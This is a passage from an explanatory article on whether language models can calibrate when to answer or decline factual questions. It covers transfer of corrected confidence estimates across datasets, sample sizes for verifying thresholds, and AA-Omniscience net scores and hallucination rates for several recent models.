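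On the trivia questions, the selector allowed more answers than the corrected estimate did, and fewer of them were wrong. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than declining all the questions. The grading required an exact match with a listed answer, so some acceptable answers were marked wrong. After people reviewed a sample and corrected its grades, the selector still scored slightly below zero on NQ-Open.

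Moon found the same weakness. With estimates corrected on TriviaQA, a 75% threshold let through 29% of the answers to PopQA's more obscure questions and scored worse than always declining. Correcting the estimates on PopQA and using them on TriviaQA was safer, because they were then too low. A developer who corrected an assistant's estimates on questions about famous bridges and then used them for questions about new medicines would risk estimates that were too high, which would lead the assistant to assert too many wrong answers.

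Correcting the estimates for one subject may not take many questions. In a test on OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, correcting them with 100 questions with known answers did not beat always declining, but using 200 did. Pharmacists could check a few hundred pairs of medicines fairly quickly. A threshold of 98% is much harder to verify. If the program lets through 200 reassurances and 2% of them are wrong, the developer will see about four errors, too few to confidently rule out a true rate of 4%.

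Even on familiar questions, the gains shrink as the threshold rises. When Moon corrected the estimates using the same kinds of question as in the test, the outside threshold let through 46% of answers when set at 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, it achieved about two fifths of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over always declining, and at 75% it achieved about a tenth.

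### What current models do

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best assistants of late 2026. The best recent evidence on these newer models comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the leading models scored slightly above zero. In the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

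The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the replies that weren't right, not among all the answers a model gives. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Combined with its net score, this means it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gives no full answer to the other 37%. About 93% of the answers it gives are therefore right.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, which puts its hallucination rate near 70%. Which of the two models is better depends on what an error costs:

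| Points lost for an error | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 17 | −130 |

Fable's extra right answers could be worth the extra errors in a quiz about bridges, but Gemini's caution would be worth far more when the questions are about medicines. Gemini's score stays above zero at a penalty of nine. None of the four models in Kalai's experiment scored above zero at that penalty, though they answered different questions.

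A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must get fewer than about half of the questions right.

These results are good evidence that some current models can identify fairly well which questions they can answer, but the test has a single scoring rule, so it doesn't show whether a model can apply a threshold. Fable might decline far more often if the prompt set a nine-point penalty for errors, or it might change its behavior as little as Moon's small models did. To find out, a developer would have to ask the same questions at several thresholds, with more than one wording, and check whether the model answers fewer as the threshold rises. This needn't be expensive,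 since Kalai and colleagues spent less than $2,800 on their experiment with four models and 4,326 questions.
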